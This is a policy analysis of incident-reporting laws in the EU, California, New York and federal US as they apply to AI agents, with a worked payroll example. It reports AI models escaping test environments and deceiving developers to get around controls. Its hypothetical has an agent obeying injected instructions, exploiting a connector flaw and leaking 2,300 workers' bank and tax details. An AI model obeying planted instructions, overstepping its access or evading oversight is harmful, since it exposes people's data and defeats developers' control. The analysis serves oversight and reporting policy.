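| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a manufacturer's product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72. Final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after notification for an incident | National response team and ENISA | Reporting duty in force since September 11, 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a company in a covered sector | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority | In force through national laws |
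| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Depends on high-risk rules that EU negotiators agreed to postpone, mostly to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
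| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority able to respond in the urgent case | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
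| US critical infrastructure rule | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Not yet in force |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duty comes closest to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Manufacturers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. It is doubtful whether an agent that exploits a flaw during a test counts as a malicious actor. JFrog's case arose in July, before the duty began, but a European software maker could face the same question today.

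The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. It leaves the details to national laws, and several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most capable models specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay." A developer that follows the code reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days and a death within ten.

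SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which leaves out nearly every company that only uses agents. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

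The US rule on critical infrastructure incident reporting has been in development since Congress passed the underlying law, CIRCIA, in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes a missed statutory deadline and further delays. CISA also missed the September target, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review on November 10. Meanwhile, CISA has added more detail on attackers' techniques to its existing incident reporting form.

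### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal law had overridden the California or New York rules by early December. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order cannot repeal them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would override state rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits for frontier developers. Developers would instead report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws affected.

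The bill would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so an escape from a test environment might qualify. This would make the reports more instructive than those under SB 53, although the bill specifies little about what they must contain and gives the department no power to demand documents. If Congress passed it, developers would report to fewer recipients, and probably about more events.

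### A payroll incident in Hamburg and California

Suppose a payroll company in Hamburg, with 200 employees and an office in Sacramento, offers an agent that answers questions about payslips. The company built the agent on another developer's model and runs it in the company's cloud. The agent accesses employers' records through a connector, a program that employers install on their own servers.

An attacker sends a question with hidden instructions. The agent follows them, exploits an unknown flaw in the connector and leaks the Social Security and bank account numbers of 900 workers at a fruit packer in Fresno. It also leaks the tax and bank details of 1,400 workers at a German brewery. The payroll company confirms all this at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, December 1, 2026, and tells both employers by noon.

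The leak involves personal data, so two more kinds of law apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the brewery to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours. California's data breach law requires the packer to tell its workers within 30 days.

| Who must hear | From whom | By when | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brewery and the packer | Payroll company | Without delay | GDPR and California's breach law |
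| Germany's cybersecurity agency, about the break-in | Payroll company | Warning by 9 a.m. on December 2, notification by 9 a.m. on December 4 | NIS2 |
| The German response team and ENISA, about the flaw | Payroll company | The same times | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Employers that use the connector | Payroll company | Promptly, with no fixed hour | Cyber Resilience Act |
| The data protection authority | Brewery | Noon on December 4 | GDPR |
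| The brewery's workers | Brewery | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | GDPR |
| The packer's workers | Packer | December 31 | California's breach law |
| California's attorney general | Packer | 15 days after it tells the workers | California's breach law |

If the payroll company filed its NIS2 notification on December 4, its final report would be due on January 4. The final report on the flaw would be due 14 days after a fix became available.

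None of the laws written specifically for AI would apply to the payroll company. It trained no frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't cover it and the RAISE Act won't either. An agent that explains payslips would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act, and the model's developer would have little reason to report an incident that injured nobody. If the company belonged to SAFE, its confidential report to SAFE would be due on Monday, December 7, after the first two rounds of government reports.

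The same leak could lead to fewer reports if nobody had planted an instruction and the agent had found the flaw by itself while trying to correct one payslip. The GDPR would still apply because it covers accidental disclosures. But the EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers specifically cover data theft through suspected malicious action. Without suspected malice, the leak would have to meet another threshold, such as a large financial loss. The company also could not point to a malicious actor under the Cyber Resilience Act, though it might still have to report a severe incident.

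California's breach law exempts data that "an employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith. Legislators meant people and companies acting for the business, but a lawyer might argue that "agent" also covers software.

### What the laws leave out

Breach laws usually require the organization that lost the data or suffered the disruption to report it. If the payroll company's agent had broken into another organization's server, that organization might have had to file within 24 hours without knowing whose agent it was, while the payroll company, which had the logs, might not have had to report at all. Under the same rules, Hugging Face would have had more legal duties in July than OpenAI. SAFE and the agencies' practices instead start with the company that runs the agent, which is their most useful addition to existing law.

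Reporting near misses is mostly voluntary. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act both let companies report them but don't require it. If an employee at the payroll company had stopped the agent's message, the company would not have had to tell anyone outside. Hoefer cites research from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting rules to near misses.

The other large omission is testing before release. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model or system goes on the market. SB 53 can apply to unreleased models, but its injury requirement would have excluded the break-ins of summer 2026. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. Nobody can check that estimate, partly because no law in force required developers to count such escapes.

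*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before release, a developer would write down the claims that led it to believe a system does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. If a developer had claimed that its agent could not leave a restricted network, a single harmless escape would count as an incident. This rule would capture many useful near misses, but it would also give developers a reason to make claims too vague for any event to weaken. It would also miss events during tests before release unless developers had to write their claims earlier.

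### Where SAFE would help and where it would repeat

SAFE would add another report for the payroll company, whose staff would already be reporting to German and EU authorities, two employers and the connector's users in the same week. American utilities have a similar complaint. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) says a government panel heard that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the critical infrastructure rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

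In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) proposes tying each reporting duty to a public purpose. By that standard, an early warning to a response team helps contain an attack, and a notice to workers lets them protect their bank accounts. A report to SAFE on day four would serve neither purpose well. It would be worth writing only if it explained how the agent had failed, so that other companies could test their own agents. California plans a slightly similar annual summary of critical safety incidents, without names, beginning in 2027. That summary may contain very little because the law defines such incidents narrowly.

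SAFE could therefore accept a copy of the company's government notification as the first report, with personal data and details of unpatched flaws removed. The company would write new material only for a later report on the agent's instructions, permissions and failed safeguards. In a related proposal from November 2025, the European Commission suggested that companies file reports under several EU laws through one entry point.

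The case for SAFE is much stronger for near misses, failed tests and break-ins by a member's own agent, because few of these reach any authority. The agencies' new channels would cover some of the same events, and a developer that uses them may see little reason to report again to an alliance. But an accounting firm in Lisbon cannot learn from a report that stays with the NSA. SAFE could fill that gap if members also used it for near misses and internal failures.
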